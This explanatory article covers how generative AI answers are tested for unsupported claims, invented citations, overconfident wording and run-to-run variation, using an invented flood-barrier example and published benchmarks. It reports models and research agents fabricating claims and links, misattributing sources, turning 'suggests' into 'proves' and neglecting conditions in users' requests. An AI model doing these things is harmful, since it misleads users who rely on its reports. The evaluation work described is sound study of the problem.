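# Testing generative AI for unsupported claims, wrong citations, overconfidence and answers that change between runs

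## Why is generated text hard to score?

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images or computer code, in response to a request. The software that produces text is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue almost any passage with plausible words. Chatbots and writing assistants run on such models. Their answers are often correct, but they can also contain unsupported claims, cite works that do not exist, present guesses as certainties, and vary when the same request is repeated.

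Testing for these faults is harder than testing most earlier kinds of machine learning. A spam filter, for example, is a classifier that labels each email "spam" or "not spam". To test it, an engineer runs it on 1,000 emails that people have already labelled and counts how many of its labels match this answer key. If 940 match, the accuracy is 94%. Scoring requires no further judgement, because people have already decided the correct label for each email and the filter can only return one of the same two labels.

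Testers can use the same procedure on a language model if they give it multiple-choice questions, but most people use these models to write. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of government institutes, separates multiple-choice evaluations from open-ended ones, which have many possible correct responses and for which objective grading criteria are often hard to define. Most of the difficulty comes from the way a model produces text.

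### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

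Suppose the text so far is "The barrier opened in", and suppose, to keep things simple, that only three tokens can follow: "1987" with probability 0.6, "1978" with 0.3 and "1990" with 0.1. In about six runs out of ten the sentence will end in 1987, and in about three it will end in 1978. A setting called temperature changes these odds. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

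pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the three probabilities are the ones just given. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the favourite wins more often, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The formula has no value at T = 0, but as T approaches zero the favourite takes all the probability, and "temperature zero" in practice means that the software always picks the token with the highest score. Two further settings narrow the draw: top-k keeps only the k likeliest tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

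No step in this loop compares "1978" with a record of when the barrier opened. The 0.3 is the probability that this token comes next, not the probability that the barrier opened in 1978. Many current systems can search the web before they answer. This helps because the retrieved text is added to the text so far and shifts the probabilities, but the same loop still produces the answer.

### What an answer key cannot cover

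Generated text is hard to score because no answer key lists every acceptable statement. "The barrier opened in 1987" and "the town has had a barrier since 1987" state the same fact, but a program that compares strings of characters will accept one and reject the other. An answer may also contain correct statements that the question's author never thought of. A person or a program therefore has to judge meaning, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Testers can avoid this problem by asking only questions with short fixed answers, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to test what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know.

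Citations give a reader something to check, but they can be wrong too. Unlike the entries in a library catalogue, which somebody recorded, the author, title and year in generated text are tokens like any others, so a model can produce a plausible surname and year whether or not the work exists. If the system has searched the web, the reference may well belong to a real page, but the sentence that ties a claim to that page is still generated. A tester must therefore check both that the source exists and is the work it is said to be, and that it supports the claim attached to it. If the first check fails, the error is a reference failure; if the second fails, it is a content failure.

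Confidence is also harder to measure in generated text. A spam filter typically returns a number with its label, say 0.97, and a tester can gather all the emails that scored 0.97 and count how many were spam. Prose expresses confidence through wording, such as "clearly", "it appears that", or a flat assertion with no qualification. Token probabilities are a poor substitute for a confidence score. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long sentences score low even when they are true. Equivalent wordings also split the total between them. If a model gives "opened in 1987" and "has been open since 1987" a probability of 0.5 each, neither figure shows that the model produces the same fact every time. The wording can also misstate the strength of the evidence. *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026), from the US National Institute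 of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a check that NIST built for this. One of its rules is that a source's "suggests" must not become "proves" in the text that cites it.

Finally, the text to be scored changes from run to run. Suppose a model generates 100 tokens, and at each step the most likely token has a probability of 0.95. The chance that a run chooses the most likely token every time is about 0.6% (0.95^100). Most of the resulting differences are harmless changes in wording, but some change a fact, such as a date from 1987 to 1978, so a score from a single run depends partly on luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to run each test item several times, and notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero.

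### False and unsupported

An invented example makes it easier to keep the different faults apart. The town of Carrow Sands, its flood barrier and every source in the example are made up. A resident gives a chatbot the council's leaflet about the barrier and asks what the barrier is like and how well it has worked. The chatbot, which can also search the web, returns four statements:

1. The Carrow Sands barrier opened in 1987.
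2. It is 240 metres long.
3. It has clearly halved flood damage in the town, as Tebbutt showed in a 2009 report.
4. The council replaced the gates in 2015, according to an article by Marsh in the 2016 volume of the *Journal of Tidal Structures*.

The facts below are also invented. The barrier opened in 1987, and the leaflet gives the correct year. The barrier is 204 metres long, but the printer swapped two digits, so the leaflet gives 240. Tebbutt's report exists, but it concludes that the barrier "may have reduced" damage in the harbour district and gives no figure for the town, where damage fell by about a fifth. The council replaced the gates in 2015 and posted a notice about it on its website, but the leaflet does not mention the gates. Marsh's article does not exist.

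With the leaflet as the evidence, each statement lands in a different cell:

| | The leaflet supports it | The leaflet does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1. Opened in 1987 | 4. Gates replaced in 2015 |
| False | 2. 240 metres long | 3. Flood damage halved |

A statement is false if it doesn't match the facts, but whether it is unsupported depends on the evidence the tester has chosen to check it against. Statements 1 and 3 get the same result on both tests. Statement 2 accurately repeats a mistake from its source, so a tester who counts falsehoods will mark it wrong, while a tester who counts unsupported claims will accept it. Statement 4 is true but unsupported, so it gets the opposite results.

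Whether a test should check generated text against its source or against the facts depends on how the text will be used. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants only what is in the contract, so a true sentence from elsewhere is a defect. An engineer ordering steel to repair a barrier needs its real length, even if the leaflet gives a different one. Many tests check for support rather than truth partly because support is easier to check. A tester can decide whether a leaflet supports a statement by reading the leaflet, but finding out whether the statement is true may require a trip to the archive.

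### Three kinds of evidence

The leaflet is a supplied document, which is the narrowest kind of evidence. A tester can also check a claim against the source that the answer cites for it, or against the world at large, which in practice usually means whatever a web search turns up. The four statements fare differently under each:

| Statement | Supplied leaflet | Cited source | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
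| 1. Opened in 1987 | Supports it | None cited | Supports it |
| 2. 240 metres long | Supports it | None cited | Contradicts it |
| 3. Damage halved | No support | Exists, no support | Contradicts it |
| 4. Gates replaced | No support | Does not exist | Supports it |

A tester who uses the leaflet finds two of the four statements unsupported, a rate of 50%. A tester who uses a search engine also gets 50%, but the first rejects statements 3 and 4, while the second rejects 2 and 3. A tester who checks only citations rejects both of the statements that have them, a rate of 100%. A percentage of unsupported claims means little unless the reader knows which evidence the testers used and which claims they counted.

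Claims are easiest to check against supplied documents, because the evidence is complete and everyone can read the same pages. NIST gives a similar reason for building its own trial system on a fixed collection of documents, which removes the search step and determines in advance what a correct answer can contain. Checking cited sources takes more effort, since the tester must find each source and read enough of it. The open web is the hardest to check against, because a failed search does not prove that support is lacking, and pages contradict one another. If the council had put its leaflet online, a search could have found "support" for the 240 metres as well.

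### Hallucination and confabulation

Researchers and journalists usually call such faults hallucinations, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test built on multi-turn conversations, defines hallucination only as ungrounded output, meaning output supported by neither the documents in the conversation nor the knowledge the model absorbed in training. The definition excludes faulty reasoning, searches that retrieve irrelevant pages, and stale or skewed training data. The training part of the definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely tell what a model learned from. *HALLUHARD* therefore requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim, and counts a claim as hallucinated if either the reference or the content fails.

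In one of their examples, a model correctly cited SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions for testing models, but wrongly described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. Under the same rule, statement 4 about Carrow Sands is a hallucination even though the council did replace the gates.

Official vocabulary differs. The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the term "confabulation", which it defines as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The definition also takes in output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts something earlier in the same context. NIST treats the problem as a natural result of a design that predicts the next token from statistical patterns, and considers it particularly relevant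 to long answers to open-ended prompts. Its stated objection to "hallucination", which it takes from commenters on the draft, is that the word attributes human characteristics to software. (Psychiatrists use "confabulation" for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive, so it is not obvious that the replacement escapes the objection.)

NIST's term, "confabulation", covers some statements that "unsupported claim" does not, and leaves out others. Statement 2 matches the leaflet exactly, but it is a confabulation because it is false and confidently stated. The claim in statement 4 is true, so it does not meet the main definition. The made-up article does count, because NIST includes confabulated citations that purport to justify an answer.

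NIST has since published guidance, mostly in draft, on how to test such systems. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft that covers how to choose a test, run it and report the results. Public comment closed at the end of March, and NIST's list of updates included no final version as of early December 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft published in August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to assemble an assessment for their own purposes. NIST is also revising the parent framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which still lists the 2024 volume that uses the term "confabulation".

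### Judge models and deep research agents

One person can check four statements about a flood barrier within an afternoon, but checking thousands of statements in law or medicine takes experts. The research organisation RAND says the cost and slowness of expert grading are the main constraint on testing language models at scale. Many testers therefore use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, typically by following written criteria. Judge models also make errors, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to compare a representative sample of a judge model's grades with human grades.

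The demand for such graders has grown with the deep research agent, a system that runs many web searches and returns a long report with citations. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, searches the web and summarises the results, and later steps build on those summaries. The paper distinguishes two kinds of error in the agent's claims. In a misattribution, the cited page does not support the claim, though another page the agent retrieved may. In a fabrication, nothing the agent retrieved supports the claim, even if the claim cites a real page.

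## How is a long answer tested for unsupported claims?

Most tests of a long answer follow the same five steps, whether the evidence is a leaflet or the whole web. The tester splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense by itself, finds relevant evidence, labels the claim supported or unsupported, and computes a rate from the labels. Language models now do much of this work. Each step involves choices, and these can greatly change an answer's score.

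### From an answer to a rate

Testers split answers because a sentence can be partly right. One of the chatbot's statements about Carrow Sands was that the barrier "has clearly halved flood damage in the town, as Tebbutt showed in a 2009 report". Suppose a tester checks this against Tebbutt's report, which concludes only that the barrier "may have reduced" damage in the harbour district. If the tester treats the sentence as a single claim, it fails, and the share of supported claims is 0%. A model that splits the sentence into atomic claims might return these four:

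- Flood damage in the town has halved.
- Tebbutt wrote a report.
- The report dates from 2009.
- The report shows that flood damage in the town has halved.

The report supports the claims about its author and its date, so the score is now 50%, and the chatbot's one mistake counts twice. A model that splits the sentence more finely might add that Carrow Sands is a town, that it has a flood barrier and that floods have caused damage there. The report supports all three of these claims, which raises the score to five out of seven, or 71%, even though the sentence is no better than when it scored 0%.

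Splitting can also make a correct claim inaccurate. If the chatbot had correctly written that the barrier "may have reduced damage in the harbour district", a careless split could turn this into "the barrier reduced damage", which the report does not support. To prevent this, Zhan and colleagues instruct their splitting model to keep conditions and qualifiers attached to what they qualify. They also tell it to discard speculative statements, which it recognises by words such as "may" and "likely". In one of their examples, a sentence stating that a method improved performance by 15% yields a claim to check, but the same sentence with "likely" added yields none. The rule is reasonable because guesses are hard to verify, but it leaves hedged statements out of the count, so the rate covers only what the system asserted without hedging.

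In a pilot study, human annotators struggled to agree on which claims in scientific text were worth checking. The pilot was part of *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 language models on 2,500 scientific concepts.

After the split, each claim has to make sense on its own. "It is 240 metres long" is useless as a search query, so a model replaces "it" with "the Carrow Sands barrier". If the model picks the wrong noun, such as one of the gates, the checker will test a claim that isn't in the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the GPT-5 models, describes a way to reduce this risk. The grader receives claims in batches of ten, with the original question and the full answer, and can look up what "it" refers to.

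If the document is short, the judge model can read all of it to find the evidence. With longer material, a program usually splits the text into passages and gives the judge the ones closest in meaning to the claim. If the program misses the right passage, a supported claim will look unsupported.

A grader can use more than two labels. OpenAI's grader marks each claim true, false or unsure, so the tester must decide how to count the unsure claims. With 90 true claims, 4 false and 6 unsure, the error rate is 4% if the tester counts the unsure claims as correct, 10% if the tester counts them as errors, and 4.3% if the tester leaves them out.

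An error rate can be calculated per claim or per answer. Suppose every answer contains 25 claims, and each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that an answer contains no unsupported claims is 0.99^25, or about 78%, so about 22% of answers would contain at least one. Testers could therefore correctly report an error rate of either 1% or 22% for the same set of answers, depending on whether they count claims or answers.

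### When the evidence is a supplied document

When a claim is checked against a supplied document, its label depends on whether the document entails it. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. A leaflet that gives 1987 as the opening year entails that the barrier opened before 1990. It contradicts the claim that the barrier opened in 1978, and it neither entails nor contradicts the claim that the council has replaced the gates. Researchers call sorting pairs of texts into these three groups natural language inference, and small models trained for it can sort thousands of pairs with little compute. Zhan and colleagues use one as a first filter, then use a large language model for the claims that the small model cannot settle. A test for unsupported claims normally fails any claim that the document does not entail, even if the document does not contradict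 it.

Strict logic would reject many useful paraphrases, so most testers apply a looser standard. If a leaflet says that the barrier closes before storm surges, most readers would conclude that the barrier protects the harbour, although the leaflet never states it. Judge models have to classify such claims as fair readings or additions, even though there is no sharp line between the two.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, included a test of this kind in its FACTS suite, launched on 9 December 2025. The suite has four parts: questions about images, short questions that a model must answer from memory, short questions that it can answer with a search engine, and long answers based on a document. It has 3,513 public examples, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, also holds a private set so that developers cannot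 tune their models to all the questions.

The part that uses documents is called FACTS Grounding. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) report in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that hired writers paired documents of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as finance, medicine and law, with requests that need a long answer. The writers avoided requests that called for creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge. Each example includes an instruction to use only the document. The test has 1,719 examples, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI tests. The second version, released with the suite, uses the same examples.

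Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each assess the answer as a whole. An answer passes only if the prompt supports every claim in it that needs support. The score is the percentage of answers that pass, averaged over the two judges. A model could pass such a test by writing almost nothing, so the judges also disqualify answers that don't adequately address the request. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons revenue fell and gets the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This reply fails even though the document in the prompt fully supports it.

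The table gives some of the December 2025 scores, with results from the suite's memory questions for comparison. The grounding scores have a margin of error of two to three points.

| Model | Long answers from a document | Short questions from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
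| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

By March 2026 a newer model, GPT-5.2, led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Because the test scores whole answers, even a low error rate per claim can make many answers fail. If GPT-5's answers contained 25 claims each and errors were independent, its pass rate of 69.6% would correspond to an error in about 1.4% of claims.

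The scores also depend heavily on the judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, led the first version of the test with 83.6% on the same prompts, but that version used three older judges. When Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings, the new pair turned out to be stricter, so the lower scores since then do not mean that models have got worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83% of the answers that people had accepted as grounded, and GPT-5 passed 73%. If those figures hold for the full test, a system whose every answer satisfied a human rater would score only about 78%, so a leader at 76% may have much less than 24 points of room to improve.

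Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard for a simpler task, summarising an article. It renewed the test in late 2025 because the leading models all scored close together near the top of the old one. The new test has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are easy to read, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and the rest are hard, such as a page from a chip's reference manual. Vectara instructs the model to use only the article and to keep the summary within 20% of its length, and adds "Do not infer."

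Vectara then scores each summary from 0 to 1 with its own commercial detector, HHEM. It counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that do. Refusals don't count towards the rate, so Vectara separately publishes how often each model agreed to write a summary. At launch, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%.

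Vectara's commercial interest is a reason to treat these numbers with care, though it doesn't make them wrong. The leaderboard advertises the detector that produces the scores, and Vectara ends its announcement by recommending the detector to readers who need fewer hallucinations. The articles are private, so outsiders can't check the ranking by running another detector on them.

### Does the test measure invention or disobedience?

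Both FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard tell the model to stay within the text, then check its answer for anything that goes beyond it. A model can therefore fail for adding a correct fact, just as it can for inventing one. Suppose a summary of the council's leaflet calls the barrier "nearly forty years old", which can be worked out from the opening year and today's date. Most readers would welcome this, but Vectara's instruction "Do not infer" rules it out. FACTS is somewhat more lenient because its judges can excuse claims that need no grounding, though they have to decide which claims qualify.

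The scores in the table fit this objection. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the memory questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 30.7%, yet the two are level on grounding. OpenAI's o3 did better than GPT-5 on the memory questions but scored about half as high on grounding. A model that has learned more facts, or that reasons longer before answering, has more material to add to a summary, which could also explain why a small model leads Vectara's list. But the scores don't prove this, because answer length could also explain them. Under the FACTS rule, an answer with more claims has more chances to fail. To settle the matter, testers would have to check how many of the unsupported claims are true, which neither score measures.

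These tests measure whether a model sticks to the document it is given, which is what matters to the lawyer with the contract. They provide much weaker evidence of how often a model will mislead someone who asks an ordinary question with no document attached.

### When the evidence is the world at large

For questions without a document, the standard method goes back to FActScore, a measure from 2023. Its developers asked models for biographies, split them into atomic claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The score for one answer is

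FActScore = supported claims / all claims

and a model's score is the average over the answers it gives. This is precision, the share of what a system says that the evidence supports. As Abu Ahmad and colleagues point out, it takes no account of recall, the share of what the system should have said that it did say.

A model can get high precision by saying little. If it answers a request for a biography with "She was a scientist", it scores 100% if that claim is supported. FActScore partly corrects for this by penalizing short answers. If an answer has n claims and n is below a threshold γ, usually 10, its score is multiplied by exp(1 − γ/n). An answer with five claims, all supported, then scores 0.37 instead of 1. The penalty doesn't apply above the threshold, so an answer with eleven safe, supported claims still scores higher than one with a hundred informative claims, one of them unsupported.

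In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators published a fuller solution, consisting of a question set called LongFact and a checker called SAFE. LongFact's questions, written by a language model, ask for detailed answers about particular things (such as people or places) or broad concepts. SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, drops those that are irrelevant to the question, and searches Google for the rest. A judge model then decides whether the search results support each claim.

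With S supported claims, N unsupported ones, and K as the number of supported claims that a reader would want, the score is

precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

or zero if there are no supported claims. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two numbers, which stays low if either of them is low. Take an answer with 25 claims, of which 20 are supported, and a reader who wants 64. Precision is 20/25 = 0.80, recall is 20/64 = 0.31, and F1 is 0.45. The next table sets this answer beside a very short one and a very long one.

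| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 64 | F1 at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Medium | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Long | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The short answer has the highest precision but the lowest F1 score. However, the F1 scores depend on K, which the tester chooses. With K set to 20, the medium answer has full recall and scores 0.89, the same as the long one. Testers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they have collected, so K reflects how much models write, which may be far from what a reader wants. Abu Ahmad and colleagues arrived at a K of 19 for their 200-word paragraphs.

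The term "recall" is also misleading, because the formula only counts supported claims. True recall would require a list of the facts that belong in a good answer, and an open question has no such list. An answer with sixty-four trivial but supported facts about a flood barrier gets full recall even if it leaves out whether the barrier works.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran both kinds of measure on the same paragraphs. They used a version of FActScore that takes its evidence from scientific survey papers and penalizes short answers, and VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that uses Google results and an F1 score. Although they used the same model to split the text into claims for both, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.22, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. The researchers attribute the gap mostly to the different sources of evidence, but the formulas also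 differ, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. A model that looks reliable on one of these measures may not look reliable on the other.

SAFE's judge model can make mistakes because it reads only snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. A snippet from Tebbutt's report might break off just before "in the harbour district", and the judge would then wrongly accept a claim about the whole town. The judge can also miss support when the relevant sentence is on page 40 and the snippet shows only the introduction. Newer checkers read more, and the one in *HALLUHARD*, the multi-turn test, can fetch the full text of a source.

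### What happened to LongFact

In the tests for its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used the LongFact questions with a different checker. o3 listed the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the question, and other copies of o3 checked them with a browsing tool that could open web pages. OpenAI ran the same procedure on the biography questions from FActScore.

Strong models now make so few errors on these questions that the results barely distinguish them. With web access, gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model of the GPT-5 family, had error rates of 0.7% on LongFact's concept questions, 0.8% on its questions about particular things and 1.0% on the biographies, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Weights & Biases, which makes software for developing AI models, lists rates of 4.5%, 5.1% and 5.7% for the older o3. A better model could lower gpt-5-thinking's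 rates by at most one percentage point. Differences that small could easily come from the grader, since people agreed with OpenAI's other fact-checking grader, which it uses for ChatGPT conversations, on only 75% of claims.

The biographies are still useful for testing models that cannot search. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, seven models without web access had error rates of 3.7% to 37.7% on the biographies, but only 0.8% to 5.9% on the concept questions. Broad concepts appear in thousands of documents that a model may have learned from, while the details of a person's life may appear in very few.

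A 1% error rate on LongFact is also a poor guide to accuracy in everyday use. OpenAI tested the same models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, again with browsing. In its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, several times its rate on LongFact, compared with 12.7% of o3's. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.8% of answers contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22.0% for o3.

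The chart also gives the number of correct claims per answer, so readers can check whether the newer model made fewer errors simply by saying less. It made slightly fewer correct claims, 7.2 per answer against 7.7 for o3. But based on these figures, incorrect claims fell from about 1.1 per answer to about 0.3, so shorter answers explain only a small part of the improvement.

### Checking an agent's work as well as its report

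A tester can put a deep research agent's report through the same five steps. Zhan and colleagues argue that this misses errors made earlier in the agent's work, so they check the whole record of that work. They tested six agents, five of them commercial products. Those products generally lack usable logs, so the researchers rebuilt the record from what each one displays on screen while it works. They then split the user's request into separate conditions, the plans into single actions, and the summaries and final report into claims. The 20 records that two people annotated to test the method contained about 8,800 items to check, or about 440 per record.

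The checker first compares each claim in the final report with the documents it cites, and each claim in an intermediate summary with everything the agent has retrieved. If the cited documents do not support a claim in the report, the checker searches the other retrieved documents to distinguish misattribution from fabrication. If a claim in a summary fails the first check, it may be a reflection on earlier findings, so the checker accepts it if it follows reasonably from claims already accepted.

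To check the agent's plan, a judge model reads the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the relevant earlier findings. It marks actions that depart from the request or rest on an earlier unsupported claim. The method also records which conditions in the request each action served, and counts a condition as neglected if no action served it.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on flood barriers that opened after 1980 in towns with fewer than 20,000 people. The agent never looks up any populations, and three of the five barriers it reports are in large cities. Sources may support every claim in the report, so someone who checks only the report could miss that the agent ignored the population limit. They would find this error by checking the agent's plan.

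The searches are the hardest part to score, because the error consists in something the agent left out. Zhan and colleagues gather the retrieved passages into groups with similar content and rank the groups by relevance to the request. A group counts as used if at least one of its passages supports an accepted claim. Each ignored group then adds a penalty:

penalty = size of the group × number of lower-ranked groups used / rank of the group

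If the agent ignores the most relevant group, which has six passages, and uses three less relevant groups, the penalty is 6 × 3 / 1 = 18. If the ignored group ranks sixth instead, the penalty is 6 × 3 / 6 = 3. The score is the sum of the penalties divided by the largest possible sum, so it falls between 0 and 1.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Ignored-evidence score | Neglected conditions | Actions resting on an earlier error |
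|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Fabrication and misattribution together come to 22% for each of the agents from Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity. Testing only their claims would miss a difference in how well they followed users' conditions. OpenAI's agent neglected 4% of those conditions, while the other two each neglected more than 18%.

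Zhan and colleagues built the test to provoke errors, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. They ran two other agents on a large pool of requests and kept the 75 that produced the worst results. For the remaining 25, they took solvable questions and altered a detail in each to make it impossible to answer.

An agent can do well on the ignored-evidence score by attempting less, as with precision in a written answer. The open-source agent from Salesforce has by far the best score, and the researchers say this is because it retrieves a narrower range of material, so it has less to ignore. It also neglected the most conditions. The score can also penalise an agent for leaving out a passage for a good reason, such as the passage being out of date.

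Comparisons within each agent's searches are more informative. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones, and all six agents ignored small groups more often. A fact that many pages repeat is therefore more likely to reach the report than an equally relevant fact from a single page. At Carrow Sands, the report could cover the opening, which appeared in a dozen news stories, and omit the council's one notice about the new gates. Nobody could detect this from the report, because it doesn't show what the agent found and left out.

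Researchers can also use the record to find where an error began. At most 1.8% of actions rested on an earlier error, but some early errors had lasting effects. In the agents from Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the work. For questions with a fixed solution, the researchers also had a language model look for the earliest step that made each wrong answer unavoidable. For most of the agents, that step was often a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary. A normal check could catch the claim if the final report repeated it, but not if the claim had only sent later searches in the wrong direction.

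Zhan and colleagues tested whether a better language model would reduce such faults. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce agent, left the rest of the system unchanged and reran only 20 requests. The share of error propagation that occurred in the last stage of the work barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%, and the agent's reliance on material from its early searches went from 38.9% to 39.4%. The researchers conclude that these patterns come from the way the agent organises its work. But these figures show only how errors and evidence were distributed across the stages, so they would be the same even if GPT-5 had made half as many errors at every stage.

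## Does the cited source exist?

To compare a claim with its source, a tester needs a source to open, and language models sometimes cite articles and web pages that do not exist. Suppose the chatbot had given Marsh's invented article on the Carrow Sands gates a web address and a DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for an article. A tester could look for a reference failure with four checks, and each can go wrong in both directions:

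| Check | What it can wrongly accept | What it can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link or identifier lead anywhere? | An invented address that forwards to a home page, or an identifier that belongs to another work | A page that blocks automatic visitors |
| Does a web archive hold a copy? | An invented address for which the archive saved an error page | A real page that the archive never copied |
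| Do the title and authors match a bibliographic record? | An invented title close to a real one | A real work that the database lacks or lists under another title |
| Does the identifier belong to the work named? | A distorted reference that keeps the right identifier | A paper cited under its old title |

Marsh's article should fail the third check because no database lists it. It could still pass the first check if its DOI belonged to another article, such as one about dredging.

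### Dead links and invented links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, applied the first two checks to links from commercial systems. They started with DRBench, a set of 100 research requests for which other researchers had already collected answers from 23 systems. They analysed ten of these, two of them deep research agents and eight of them language models with web search. They also put questions from ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields, to three newer models with web search. They report 53,090 links from the ten systems and 168,021 from the three. (Their counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269, so the larger figure probably covers more of the DRBench collection.)

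A program requested each link. The researchers generally classed a link as non-resolving if the server returned an error or did not respond. They then looked up each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called the link stale if the archive held a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it held none.

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Stale | Hallucinated |
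|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
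| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini's research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not resolve, and 3% to 13% counted as hallucinated. DRBench appeared in June 2025, so these systems are old as of December 2026, and the rates may not hold for their successors.

The two research agents had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight search models. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate reflects that one Google product more than research agents in general. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, which was better than the search models' average. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect either system to check.

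The ExpertQA results differ slightly because the researchers took the links from the lists of pages that each model's search tool returned. The models almost certainly did not invent these links, and the paper gives no hallucination rate for this set. Even so, 8.2% of the links did not resolve (4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). The rate varied by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The 8.2% is better read as a rough guide to how often genuine search results fail an automatic check. Most systems in the table have non-resolving rates in the same range, so a dead link alone is weak evidence that a model invented it.

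### Does a missing archive copy prove invention?

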